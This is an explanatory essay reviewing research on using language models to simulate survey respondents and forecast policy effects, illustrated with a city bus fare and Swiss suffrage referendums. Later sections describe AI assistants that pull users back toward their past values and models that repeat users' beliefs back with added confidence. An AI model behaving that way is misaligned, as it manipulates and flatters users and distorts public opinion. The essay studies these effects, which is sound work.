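In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four language models descriptions of real people and asked the models how each person had answered a survey question. Ten questions came from a US survey of social attitudes and sixteen from a survey of values in 63 countries, with about a hundred people per question. The descriptions included age, sex and education, plus race, region and politics for Americans.

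The researchers compared the models with a lookup table built from other people's answers. For any description, the table gives the most common answer among real people who fit it.

| Method | Correct, US attitudes | Correct, values in 63 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 24.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 23.6% |
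| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 17.9% |

When the researchers asked for probabilities instead of a single answer, Sonnet tied with the table on the American questions and reached 27.7% on the international ones. A standard statistical model reached 62.2% on the American questions, better than both Sonnet and the table.

Many of the international questions used a scale from 1 to 10, so a guess of 6 counted as wrong if the person had said 7. But the models still did worse than the table when near misses earned partial credit. Their guesses were off by at least 1.83 points on average, compared with 1.74 for the table.

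Part of the problem is that such descriptions reveal little about a person. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) used a statistical model to predict how 263 Lithuanian employees answered a survey about their work. The model used eleven facts about each employee, including age, education and job level. Its forecasts were only 1.0% better than giving everyone the same forecast, based on how often other employees chose each answer.

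Models can predict a person's answers to political questions more easily if they know the person's party. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, tested models on 30 policy questions that 17,673 Americans had answered in the 2021 Cooperative Election Study. The abstract of their draft lists the number of models as 18, but the results cover about 30. The best, an older version of Anthropic's Claude, was right 72% of the time and made 35% fewer errors than always predicting the majority answer would. The models relied heavily on party affiliation, so they would be less useful for an issue like bus fares if opinion did not follow party lines.

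The strongest positive result for simulating individuals comes from giving the model far more information about each person. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes how Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans in depth and built a simulated version of each. The simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. For example, if people repeated 80% of their earlier answers, a simulation that matched 68% would score 85%.

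That is impressive, because no method can be expected to predict random changes in people's answers. But somebody has to interview each person first. A city could use such simulations to predict how residents it had already interviewed would answer new questions, but not to avoid talking to residents.

### A population's average

A simulation can get many individuals wrong and still get the total right if its errors cancel out. Chen and colleagues found that models asked for probabilities closely reproduced the overall spread of Americans' answers. The models scored between 0.011 and 0.023 on a measure where 0 means identical spreads and 1 means completely different ones.

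However, a close match does not prove that the model has simulated individual people. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) cites Doudkin's argument that a model could match a published survey by estimating the overall result directly. The result might even have been in the model's training data. Questions that pollsters rarely ask are therefore a better test.

Verasight, a company that sells polls of real people, has run four such tests. The latest, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026), drew 1,000 people from US census data and used about 15,000 real interviews to estimate each person's party, ideology and past vote. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then gave probabilities for their answers to 16 questions.

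The simulation missed by 1.8 percentage points on which party people would vote for in Congress and by 2.1 on approval of President Trump. A fresh poll of 1,000 real people would be about that far off by chance. But the simulation missed by 8.8 points on statehood for Washington, DC, 11.0 on a choice between taxes and spending, and 12.8 on how much people had heard about a US strike in Venezuela. Its average error was 6.6 points. An earlier Verasight test, on subjects such as health care and education, had an average error of 14.5 points.

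A question about a city's bus fare is more like the budget question than the question about Trump. Pollsters have asked Americans about their president thousands of times, but they have probably never asked this city's residents about a fare of 2.50 euros.

Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced Verasight's error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. In a real poll, surveying ten times as many randomly chosen people would cut the error due to chance by about two-thirds. But a larger sample does not average out errors that lean in the same direction, as is also true of the votes of personal agents.

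Verasight has a commercial reason to find fault with simulated polls, but the academic test on the Cooperative Election Study gave similar results. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest average error, missing the true level of support by 8.2 points. It misidentified the majority position on 5 of the 30 issues.

Shor and colleagues also shuffled the order of each person's listed characteristics, without changing the facts or the wording. They ran 100 shuffles for 200 people, using GPT-3.5. Depending on the order, simulated support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. GPT-3.5 is an old model and newer ones may vary less, but a council would want to see the results of this test before trusting a single figure.

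Some simulations have matched real answers more closely. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) compared simulated answers with 1,482 face-to-face interviews in Chile. The simulated answers were more than 90% accurate on questions about trust in institutions. Accuracy varied much more on other questions and was lower on those about how people saw the economy.

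Newer models are not clearly better at this. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared 47 language models on the Lithuanian survey, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, using a score that combines averages, links between answers and differences between groups. The best model scored 0.813, about the same as a simple statistical model fitted to other employees' answers (0.824), and GPT-6.1 Sol came last. The newest release scored clearly lower than an earlier one in five of ten product lines, and clearly higher in none.

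The survey was small, though. A second group of 100 real employees, scored in the same way, did worse on average than the best language models. So the test can identify poor models, but it cannot show whether the best ones are as good as real people.

### Differences between groups

The council will also want to know who opposes the fare rise. Simulations have performed worst on small groups, though they are often promoted as a cheap way to study them.

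Chen and colleagues found that models exaggerate how much a person's background determines their opinions. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but explained up to 67% in the simulated answers. In the international survey, people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced a gap of 74 points.

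The researchers then asked which group a campaign would target if it relied on the simulation. Sonnet's simulation pointed to the wrong group in 50% of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. It also exaggerated group differences more than Haiku did, a smaller model from the same company.

Verasight found the opposite error, with simulated Democrats not left-leaning enough and simulated Republicans not right-leaning enough. The average error was 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. One possible reason is that Morris and colleagues had to estimate each person's party, while Chen and colleagues used what real people had reported. Mislabelling some Republicans as Democrats would make the two groups look more alike. Because simulations can err in either direction, a city could not correct them simply by shrinking every gap between groups.

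Cheaper checks can catch some bad simulations before anyone pays for a large survey. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) tests whether simulated opinions are logically consistent and whether they fit what subject experts expect. None of the nine models passed both checks on opinions relevant to fact-checking and content moderation, even when given example answers or trained further. Passing would not have proved the simulations accurate, since a consistent and plausible answer can still be wrong.

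### Correcting a simulation with real answers

Hullman and colleagues distinguish calibration with real answers from adjusting prompts until the output looks right, because calibration can come with a statistical guarantee. The simplest version for an average is:

Estimate = simulated mean + average of (real answer − simulated answer) among the people surveyed

Suppose the city simulates 10,000 residents, and 62% support the new fare. It also surveys 500 real residents chosen at random, and 51% support the fare. A simulation of those same 500 people gives 60%. The simulation overstates support by 9 points, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 9 = 53%.

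The simulation predicted slightly lower support among the 500 people than among the other 10,000, which suggests that the random sample happened to include a few too many likely opponents. The correction adjusts for this, so 53% is a better estimate than the 51% that real people reported.

The gain in precision is small. A standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth because of the luck of the draw. For the 500 real answers alone, it is:

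√(0.51 × 0.49 / 500) = 0.022, or 2.2 points

For the corrected estimate, it depends on how often the simulation and the real person disagree. If they disagree in 21% of cases, the differences between real and simulated answers have a variance of 0.21 − 0.09², or about 0.202. The standard error is then:

√(0.202 / 500 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 10,000) = 0.021, or 2.1 points

The 10,000 simulated answers are worth about as much as surveying another 85 real people.

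In this example, using the simulation would make the city's estimate less precise if the simulation disagreed with real people more than about 25% of the time. In the Cooperative Election Study test, even the best model disagreed with real people 28% of the time. At that rate, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of 2.4 points, so the city would do better to ignore the simulation.

Statisticians avoid this by giving the simulation a weight, written λ:

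Estimate = 51 − λ × (60 − 62)

With λ = 1 the result is 53%, as before, and with λ = 0 it is the survey's 51%. The city can choose the λ that gives the smallest standard error. With 21% disagreement, that λ is about 0.57, which gives an estimate of 52.1% and a standard error of 1.8 points. In large samples, a well-chosen λ makes the result at least as precise as the survey alone.

In practice, adding simulated responses to human data has produced modest gains. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. Another team used 100 real answers from each of two large surveys and gained up to 14%.

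The guarantee also requires that the people surveyed come from the same population as the simulated residents, or that the city reweight them to match. Their answers must not have been in the model's training data. If the city surveyed only people waiting at bus stops, the formula would correct the simulation towards the opinions of bus passengers.

A simulation can also get the total right but be wrong about particular groups. If only 50 of the 500 people surveyed have no car, the city has only 50 real answers from residents without cars, and sampling alone gives their average a standard error of about 7 points. The city might need to survey more of these residents, no matter how many it simulates.

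### Effects in experiments

A council may know that 53% of residents support a fare rise without knowing what the rise would do. Survey experiments come closer to answering this question. Researchers randomly assign people to see different messages or situations, and the difference between the groups' responses measures the effect of what they saw.

Hullman and colleagues describe two large comparisons of simulated and real experiments, one covering 70 experiments and the other 156. The correlation between simulated and real effects was roughly 0.85 in one comparison and 0.5 in the other. The 0.85 correlation is the strongest positive result on effects, and it means that those simulations were good at telling large effects from small ones.

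They were worse at judging the size of effects, which they overestimated on average. In the set of 156 experiments, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects in direction and statistical significance. But depending on the model, they produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant among real people. If the city simulated twenty ways of explaining the fare rise, it might conclude that nearly all of them would persuade people.

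*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an earlier audit of 37 models on the Lithuanian survey, therefore recommends using language models in a pilot study to find the likely direction of an effect, and ordinary statistical models to calculate how many people the full study needs.

Even an accurate simulation of an experiment may not predict a policy's effects. Participants in an experiment might spend a minute reading about a higher fare, but people who pay it every day for a year may buy a bicycle or change jobs.

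### Predicting what happens to real policies

Many policy simulations have never been compared with real events. In *GPS-BENCH*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) cite a review of 35 studies that used language-model agents. In 15 of those studies, the only check was whether the results looked plausible. Their benchmark uses the public record of 1,233 laws, regulations and other measures on AI. They tested predictions about measures from 2024 onwards, mainly with GPT-3.5, because its training data ended in September 2021.

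One task was to predict whether a measure would pass. Ordinary accuracy is misleading here. Only 14 of 558 AI-related bills in recent US Congresses became law, so a program that always predicted failure would be right 97% of the time. Balanced accuracy instead averages the share of successful measures and the share of failed measures that a program predicts correctly. The same program would get 0% of the successful measures and 100% of the failed ones, for a score of 0.50.

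| Information used | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The measure itself | 0.80 |
| The measure and the events before it | 0.89 |
| Only the country or other jurisdiction | 0.86 |

A simple rule based only on where a measure came from did better than a language model that had read about the measure. The model did slightly better than the rule when it was also given earlier events. These events provide some information about political pressure and timing that may be missing from a bill's contents.

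Even the 0.80 may be too high, because the summaries of most US bills revealed the outcome. Le and colleagues removed obvious clues such as "signed into law", but when they gave models only the titles of 329 US bills, the scores fell to between 0.51 and 0.55. Leaked outcomes may explain only part of the fall, because a title contains less useful information than a summary.

Another task was to predict whether a measure would help or harm each group it affected, such as chipmakers, regulators or consumers. The score for this task, called macro-F1, penalises both false alarms and missed cases. Suppose 60 groups gain from a set of measures and 40 lose. A model labels 50 groups as winners, and 45 of them really are. Its precision is 45/50, or 0.90, and its recall is 45/60, or 0.75. The F1 score combines them:

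F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.82

The same calculation for the losers gives 0.78, and macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.80.

Le and colleagues used this score to compare a single analysis with simulations in which a separate agent represented each group:

| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| One analysis of all groups together | 0.77 |
| Separate agents | 0.65 |
| Separate agents that revise once after seeing the others' answers | 0.64 |
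| Separate agents after three rounds of messages | 0.70 |

The elaborate simulations did worse than asking the same model one question. Whether a rule helps a group often depends on what it does to others. For instance, restricting online platforms may benefit consumers, but an agent that considers only its own interests can miss this. Separate agents also answered far too often that a measure affected them. On average, a measure affected only about 5 of the 34 possible groups.

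Messages restored some of the missing context, but longer discussions brought no steady improvement. Agents mostly wrote to others who already agreed with them. In one simulation of the 2022 US export controls on advanced chips to China, ten agents sent 270 messages over ten rounds, and none of them changed position.

GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, but the same pattern appeared with stronger ones. On an earlier version of the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.82 with a single analysis and 0.73 with separate agents. Its scores are a less reliable measure of forecasting ability because its training data may have included the outcomes.

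Longer descriptions of the agents' interests did not reliably improve scores either. They raised GPT-3.5's score with separate agents from 0.64 to 0.70 but lowered DeepSeek-V3's from 0.61 to 0.45. Adding examples of how earlier measures had affected similar groups raised DeepSeek-V3's score to 0.72. Records of real past cases seem to help more than detailed descriptions of the agents.

Agents can still suggest possibilities for an analyst to check. In a simulation of a US programme to give researchers computing power, agents for Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA each proposed working with the other. Both companies did contribute, but they made separate commitments to a government programme rather than a deal with each other.

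The modeller's instructions can also determine a simulation's outcome. In another simulation of the chip controls, when 13 agents could form coalitions freely, none of the 77 coalitions included both American and Chinese parties. When the instructions required agents to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions did. A minister who saw only the second version might think a compromise was achievable.

So a city considering a simulation of its fare rise with many agents should first ask the same model for a single overall analysis, and compare both forecasts with one from a simple rule. If the extra agents do not improve the forecast, a detailed account of their negotiations is no reason to believe it more.

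Even a perfect macro-F1 score would leave much of the council's question unanswered. The score measures only whether the predicted direction of each effect is correct, so a loss of a thousand euros counts the same as a loss of a billion. The correct answers also come mostly from people who read the evidence and judged who had gained or lost, and nobody can measure these effects directly.

### The missing counterfactual

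The effect of a fare rise is the difference between the number of trips people take with it and the number they would have taken without it, in the same city over the same period. The council can observe only one of these numbers, and the other is called the counterfactual.

Suppose residents make 200,000 trips a week, and a simulation predicts that a fare rise will reduce this to 190,000. The city raises the fare, and trips fall to 184,000, which is 6,000 fewer than predicted. If good weather would have reduced trips to 194,000 anyway, the fare rise reduced them by a further 10,000, as the simulation predicted. A comparison with a similar city that kept its old fare could help to show this, though no two cities are quite alike.

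If the council rejects a policy, it has even less evidence for checking the simulation's prediction. Suppose the simulation also predicts that free buses would attract few new passengers, so the council drops the idea. Nobody will observe how many people would have used free buses in that city that year. Evidence from a city that adopted them may help, but that city may have had better routes or fewer cars.

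Le and colleagues ran into a simpler version of this problem when they tried to record which measures fail. A new law is visible at once, but a bill may not count as rejected until the legislature adjourns, up to two years later. They found only three rejected measures recent enough that the model could not already have known the outcome, so they have saved predictions for 68 pending measures and will score them after the current US Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The results will show whether the model predicted which bills would fail, but not what those bills would have done.

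A simulation's track record therefore tends to omit cases where it was too pessimistic about a policy. The council will probably reject such a policy and never discover the mistake, whereas it may adopt a policy the simulation was too optimistic about and find out that the simulation was wrong.

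## Why might a model trained on past data repeat past preferences?

Even a simulation that describes today's residents perfectly could mislead a council that wants to change direction, because models learn from records of what people have said and done. If the city has put roads before home care for thirty years, a model trained on its budgets may do the same.

A model might repeat old preferences for four reasons. Training rewards it for matching the records, and the records only cover life under past policies. People also tend to want what seems possible to them, and a forecast can influence the outcome it predicts.

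### A reward for matching the record

An AI system trained only to predict gives the answer that is most likely given its records:

Answer = the *a* with the highest P(*a* | question, records)

Here P(*a* | question, records) is the probability of answer *a*, given the question and the records. The formula has no term for whether the answer is wise or fair.

On 1 February 1959, Swiss men voted on whether women should be able to vote in national elections. According to the Swiss Parliament, 654,939 (66.9%) voted against and 323,727 voted in favour. The men voted again on 7 February 1971, and 65.7% voted in favour.

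Suppose a model had been trained on the 1959 ballots with the same logarithmic penalty used to train language models. Its average penalty per ballot would have been lowest, at 0.63, if it gave "yes" a probability of 33.1%. If it gave "yes" 65.7%, the correct figure for 1971, the penalty would have been 0.85. Training would therefore have pushed the model away from the answer Swiss men gave twelve years later.

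This model would have given the government a good forecast by predicting that a 1959 referendum on women's suffrage would fail. But it would also have answered "no" if asked whether women should have the vote, because it had learned only what voters were likely to say. The government might then have mistaken a prediction of voters' answers for advice on what to do.

The ballots also came only from men. In surveys in Basel, Geneva and Zurich during the 1950s, large majorities of women supported women's suffrage. The modeller could have added these surveys to the training data, but would have had to decide how much women's opinions should count, which was the question on the ballot.

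A model that had learned how cantons differed would have been right about some things:

| Canton | Yes in 1959 | Yes in 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Zurich | 36.2% | 66.8% |
| Bern | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Lucerne | 21.3% | 62.7% |
| Nidwalden | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| Uri | 14.6% | 36.3% |
| Obwalden | 14.3% | 46.7% |
| Schwyz | 14.2% | 42.2% |

The four most favourable of these cantons ranked in the same order both times. But a model that held opinion at its 1959 level would have predicted a "no" in all seven, and four of them voted yes.

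Geneva, Neuchâtel and Vaud had each rejected women's suffrage in cantonal votes between 1946 and 1951, yet all three had majorities in favour in 1959. A model trained on the dates and results of these votes could have detected that opinion was moving. A model trained on past data can therefore predict a change in preferences, provided that the change has already begun to show in the data.

### When the policy changes

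Suppose the city sometimes halves bus fares for a week, and trips rise from 200,000 to 260,000. A model trained on these weeks would predict 60,000 extra trips a week if the city halved fares permanently. But people might have moved 40,000 of those trips, such as shopping trips, from other weeks. With a permanent discount, they would have no reason to wait for a cheap week, so only 20,000 extra trips might remain. After a few years, the number might rise again as families sold their second cars. The model couldn't learn this from the discount weeks, because families wouldn't sell a car in response to a one-week discount.

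The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976 about the models that governments used to manage their economies. In earlier data, unemployment had tended to be lower when inflation was higher, and some economists thought governments could accept more inflation in return for more jobs. But the pattern had depended on people not expecting the higher inflation. Workers and companies came to expect it and built it into wages and prices, and in the 1970s many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together.

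Economists responded by trying to model the reasons for people's decisions, which they hoped would be more stable than the patterns in those decisions. A simple example is the rule that a bus passenger's time is worth 20 cents a minute. If the rule is correct, it should work even for fares the city has never charged.

The errors that the Lucas critique describes don't always favour the status quo, since an old pattern can make a reform look better than it would be, as in the bus example. But models are most reliable for policies close to those governments have already tried, so a council that acts only on reliable forecasts will tend to choose small changes.

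### Wanting what seems possible

Even the reasons for people's decisions can change. Suppose a suburb has never had a bus after 8 pm. Residents have adapted by driving, working day shifts or staying at home. When the city surveys them, only 10% say they want an evening bus. A model trained on the survey would recommend against adding one, though many more people might use the bus once it existed.

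People sometimes stop wanting what they cannot have, and philosophers call the resulting wishes adaptive preferences. The philosopher Jon Elster compared them to the fable in which a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A model that learns these preferences accurately will recommend the conditions that produced them.

New experiences can also change what a person values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences transform people in ways they could not have understood beforehand. An AI assistant that keeps its user close to her present values might steer her away from such experiences.

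Vaud, Geneva and Neuchâtel let women vote in cantonal and local elections after the 1959 referendum, so Swiss men there had a chance to see women vote before 1971. In the 1971 referendum, the yes vote in these cantons was 84%, 91% and 82%, well above the national result. They had already been the most favourable cantons, so seeing women vote may explain only part of this support.

The idea of adaptive preferences is easy to misuse. In 1959 opponents of the reform founded a Federation of Swiss Women Against Women's Suffrage. A supporter of reform could have dismissed its members as people who had got used to having no vote, but they might have had other reasons. Anybody can dismiss an inconvenient opinion this way. The city can test opinions of the evening bus more fairly by running it for six months, asking residents again, and accepting the answer if they still don't want it.

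### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose a bus route carries 1,000 passengers a day, and a model forecasts that this will fall to 800 next year. In response, the city halves the number of buses, and passenger numbers fall to 780. The forecast looks accurate, although 1,000 people might have kept using the route if the city had not cut the service. The following year's model then learns from the figure of 780.

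Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this problem performative prediction in 2020. Retraining the model on new data may not solve it, because the new data come from the service the city based on the old forecast. The model can settle on a forecast that is accurate only because the city keeps acting on it. A forecast can also make itself wrong. If the city warns that the 8 am bus will be full, enough people may catch an earlier one to leave seats free.

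A forecast of defeat can prevent a vote. After several cantons had rejected women's suffrage, the Swiss government concluded in 1951 that a national vote would be premature. The vote probably would have failed. But when a national vote was held in 1959, it led three cantons to let women vote even though it failed nationally. A government that held only the referendums it expected to win would have missed that change.

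### Delay or lock-in?

If people listen to a model that repeats their old opinions, public opinion might stop changing altogether. A simple calculation shows when this would happen. Suppose support for a reform each year depends 70% on people's independent judgement and 30% on the model's answer, which repeats last year's support:

Support this year = 0.7 × independent judgement + 0.3 × support last year

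Support starts at 40%. Then a scandal or a new argument raises independent judgement to 60% and keeps it there. Support rises to 54% in the first year, 58.2% in the second and 59.5% in the third, and keeps approaching 60%, so the model delays the change but doesn't prevent it.

If the model had 90% of the influence, support would reach 42% in the first year and would not pass 50% until the seventh. It would still approach 60%, but a politician who had promised the reform might have lost office by then.

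If independent judgement merely copied last year's opinion, the result would be different:

0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 40 = 40

Support would stay at 40% forever. This lock-in happens only because nobody contributes a fresh judgement any more. If people copied half of their judgement from last year's opinion and formed the other half afresh, support would still move towards 60%, though more slowly.

The model's influence delays lasting changes in support, but it can also be useful because it softens temporary ones. Suppose a panic raises support based on independent judgement to 60% for one year before it returns to 40%. If the model has a 30% weight, overall support rises to 54% and then falls to 44.2%.

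Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, studied a more detailed version. They simulated 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant. Conditions in society keep changing, and people gradually adapt their values to fit. Each assistant learns its user's values from their interactions, but it is always slightly out of date and pulls the user back towards its old picture of them. For a single user, the equations give the following delay:

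Delay = (*p* + *u*) / (*u* × *w*)

Here *p* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *u* is how quickly it updates its picture of the user, and *w* is how quickly the user learns from changing conditions. At the researchers' usual settings (*p* = 0.1, *u* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05), the user is 40 time steps behind those conditions. The delay would be 20 steps without any pull, and 24 if the assistant updated five times as fast.

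The delay grows if institutions follow public opinion. Assistants slow changes in people's opinions, which slows institutions and leaves people with less to adapt to. If institutions adjust to average opinion at the same rate as people learn from conditions, the researchers' formula implies that society without assistants would change at half the pace set by outside pressures such as new technology. With assistants at the usual settings, it would change at a third of the pace set by those pressures.

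In one run, after a sudden change in conditions, users with less influential assistants recovered, while users with strongly influential ones stayed far behind for the rest of the simulation. They kept using their assistants throughout because the assistants still agreed with them. By the same equations, these users would eventually catch up if conditions then stayed the same, so this too is a long delay.

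These results depend heavily on the assumptions that assistants only pull people towards their own past and never offer a new fact or a better argument. Under those assumptions, a stronger pull can only make things worse. The researchers suggest that assistants should reduce their influence when conditions change and update their picture of the user faster. This would be hard in practice, because a real assistant would have to detect the change in society before its user did.

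### Have models kept up with public opinion?

The 2024 US presidential election offers one test. Almost every day of the campaign, several language models predicted what share of voters would have a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris and of Donald Trump. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared the predictions of nine versions of the models with five polls from July to October.

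All nine models overestimated Harris's popularity. The middle prediction was about 60%, which was 10 to 15 percentage points above the polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted more than 80%. The errors for Trump were smaller, usually 5 to 10 points, and whether they were too high or too low depended on the poll. Some models repeated the same figures for days, and GPT-4o's prediction for Trump never changed. With web access, models changed their answers more often but were not consistently more accurate.

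This is weak evidence that models repeat past preferences. Harris had been less popular before she became the candidate in July, so a model that copied old polls would have underestimated her support. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too little about her, or came from sources that favored her more than the public did. The question was also about the result of a poll on election day. A good forecast of a single future result need not change every day, so the unchanging answers are less of a problem than they seem.

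*Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (Kim and Cho, 2026) reports another test. Gemini 3.5 Flash and a Korean model called EXAONE each played about 8,000 invented South Koreans and answered questions about which digital services they used. Kim and Cho compared the answers with large national surveys from the summers of 2024 and 2025, one before and one after Gemini's training data ended in January 2025.

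The average error was 14 to 19 points. The models overestimated how many people had used generative AI. Kim and Cho think this may be because the models reflected society at a different time from the survey. If so, a model can overestimate as well as underestimate how much the public has changed. It may overestimate because people who write about new technology adopt it early.

The researchers then used 30% of the real answers to correct the simulation. Within the same survey, the average error for groups of a given age and sex fell from 18.3 points to 4.9 for Gemini, and from 15.1 to 4.4 for EXAONE. But when they applied the correction to the other year, it did no better than simple alternatives such as reusing the previous year's real results.

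A model may also miss the early signs of a change in opinion. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with cyber-defence experts, using surveys from several years. The models' answers varied less than the experts' and clustered near the middle. New opinions usually start with a few people who disagree strongly with everybody else, so a simulation that leaves them out gives a government less warning that opinion is changing.

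### Nine centuries of text

A few years of surveys can't show how a model would handle a slow change in moral beliefs. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to cover a much longer period in *ProgressGym*. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3 on books, laws, newspapers and other texts from that century. These 18 models stand in for the people of their time. The researchers measured the models' values with 5,104 questions on subjects such as harm, fairness and loyalty.

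Researchers have set three tests for methods of training an AI system. In the first, the system has to keep up with each century's values. In the second, it has to anticipate the values of later centuries. In the third, the model of each century's people also learns from the AI system's answers, and the researchers compare the result with actual history.

One method simply retrained the system on each century's preferences. Another tried to continue the trend, so if approval of a practice had fallen from 80% to 60%, it might train the system towards 40%. Continuing the trend should have helped in the second test, but its best score was 31.3, compared with 31.7 for simple retraining. In the test with feedback, continuing the trend came first, by 39.0 to 38.6. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory.

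The historical models are also poor substitutes for historical people; the researchers found that these models reflected changes in values only to a limited extent. One reason may be that Llama 3 was trained on a huge amount of modern text before it was trained on any from the 13th century. The historical texts also leave out many people, since nearly all are in English and few medieval peasants left any writing.

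The tests also count whatever people believed later as progress. This gives the right answer for the abolition of slavery, but a system trained in 1900 to continue trends in opinion might have endorsed eugenics, which was gaining support. A government would need some reason other than the direction of opinion to think a change was for the better.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Tianyi Qiu also led the most direct study of feedback between people and language models, *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025). It suggests that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back with added confidence, and then learn the strengthened beliefs in the next round of training. A population could eventually settle on a false belief that new evidence could hardly change.

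The paper's mathematical model relies on people counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a resident sees three late buses and tells a chatbot that the service is unreliable. The developer trains the next version on conversations like hers. When she asks this version about the buses, it tells her they are unreliable, and she treats this as independent confirmation. She is now more confident than three late buses justify, and the developer trains the following version on what she says next.

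Whether this gets out of hand depends on how many people use the model and how much the two sides trust each other. Beliefs settle on a false answer if:

Number of users × model's trust in users × users' trust in model > 1

A trust of 0.1 means counting ten pieces of the other side's evidence as one. With 100 users and a trust of 0.05 on both sides, the product of the three numbers is 0.25, and everyone eventually finds the truth. With a trust of 0.15 on both sides, the product is 2.25, and they don't. The product rises with the number of users, but large populations may be in less danger than this suggests, because Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each individual less weight as a group grows. The result also assumes that nobody realises where the model's opinions came from. A user who knew that the chatbot was partly repeating her could discount what it said.

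The researchers then simulated the process with 100 agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano. The agents held opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum on four subjects, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. They repeatedly consulted an "authority" that seemed to be an expert but only summarised the agents' own views. On all four subjects, the agents' opinions converged near one end of the scale.

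This simulation shows that the process is possible, but it probably exaggerates the risk, because the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority and the agents received no new evidence. Including real people might also have preserved more variety. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which groups repeatedly revised stories. AI-only groups lost variety, while mixed groups of people and AI balanced creativity and diversity better.

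Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year, through a website other than ChatGPT's own. They picked out ideas related to morality, politics or religion from the users' messages and measured how varied these were, on a scale from 0 (all the ideas are identical) to 1 (all are unrelated).

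Diversity fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5 Turbo. The stronger evidence comes from three dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. If new versions had learned from recent users and were feeding those users' ideas back to them, diversity should start to fall faster after each switch. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards all three times. Another analysis followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for differences in language, time and other factors. All six measures of diversity pointed downwards after new versions arrived, but only two results were statistically significant.

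The drops have several other possible explanations. People may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other. A new version that was better at certain tasks could have attracted more conversations about them. Users who found the answers repetitive may have left, which would change the mix of users who remained. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

The timing also fits the hypothesis less well than it first appears. Two of the three switches were between versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose main training text ended in 2021, so these versions could have picked up users' recent ideas only in later stages of training. Also, people can ask a chatbot about fewer moral questions without having changed their minds about any of them.

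*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) reports that no study has yet followed the full loop from people's opinions into a model, back to people and into the next model. This loop might not lead to uniformity. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) raises the possibility that models could grow further apart if people with different politics chose different ones. Each group would then hear its own past opinions, and the country would stay divided.

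### Can a model go beyond its records?

Developers first train language models to predict text, then train them further in ways that move them away from the average of their data. This shift may be one reason for the models' left-leaning answers on Smartvote. Giarimpampa and colleagues cite research showing that such further training also makes simulated survey answers less representative.

So a model's answer to a question about women's rights may differ from the most common answer in its training text. But the developer's preferences are also those of particular people at a particular time, and they will also become outdated. In an extension of their simulation, Tomašev and colleagues found that values set by a developer pulled different communities towards the same position, even when the communities had little contact.

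A model can also write arguments for a minority view if asked. The records of 1959 contained the losing side's arguments as well as the winning side's votes. Thirty years earlier, 249,237 people had signed a petition for women's suffrage. A language model trained on Swiss newspapers of the time could probably have written a strong speech in favour, even if it predicted a heavy defeat. But the government would have seen that speech only if an official had thought to request it.

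Some evidence suggests that models can weaken people's beliefs as well as reinforce them. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and others in which short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A system that can do this doesn't have to repeat its users' opinions, though its developer could use the same ability to spread a belief.

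A system trained on past data can still produce something new. AI systems have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so they cannot have copied the solutions from their training data.

### New means and new aims

In mathematics, people choose what to prove, and a program can check whether a proof succeeds. An AI system can try thousands of approaches that no mathematician has used and keep one that works. Some of the city's work is similar. If the council wants every resident to live within a ten-minute walk of a bus stop, a system could find a cheaper network than any planner has drawn, and the city could check the walking times and the cost.

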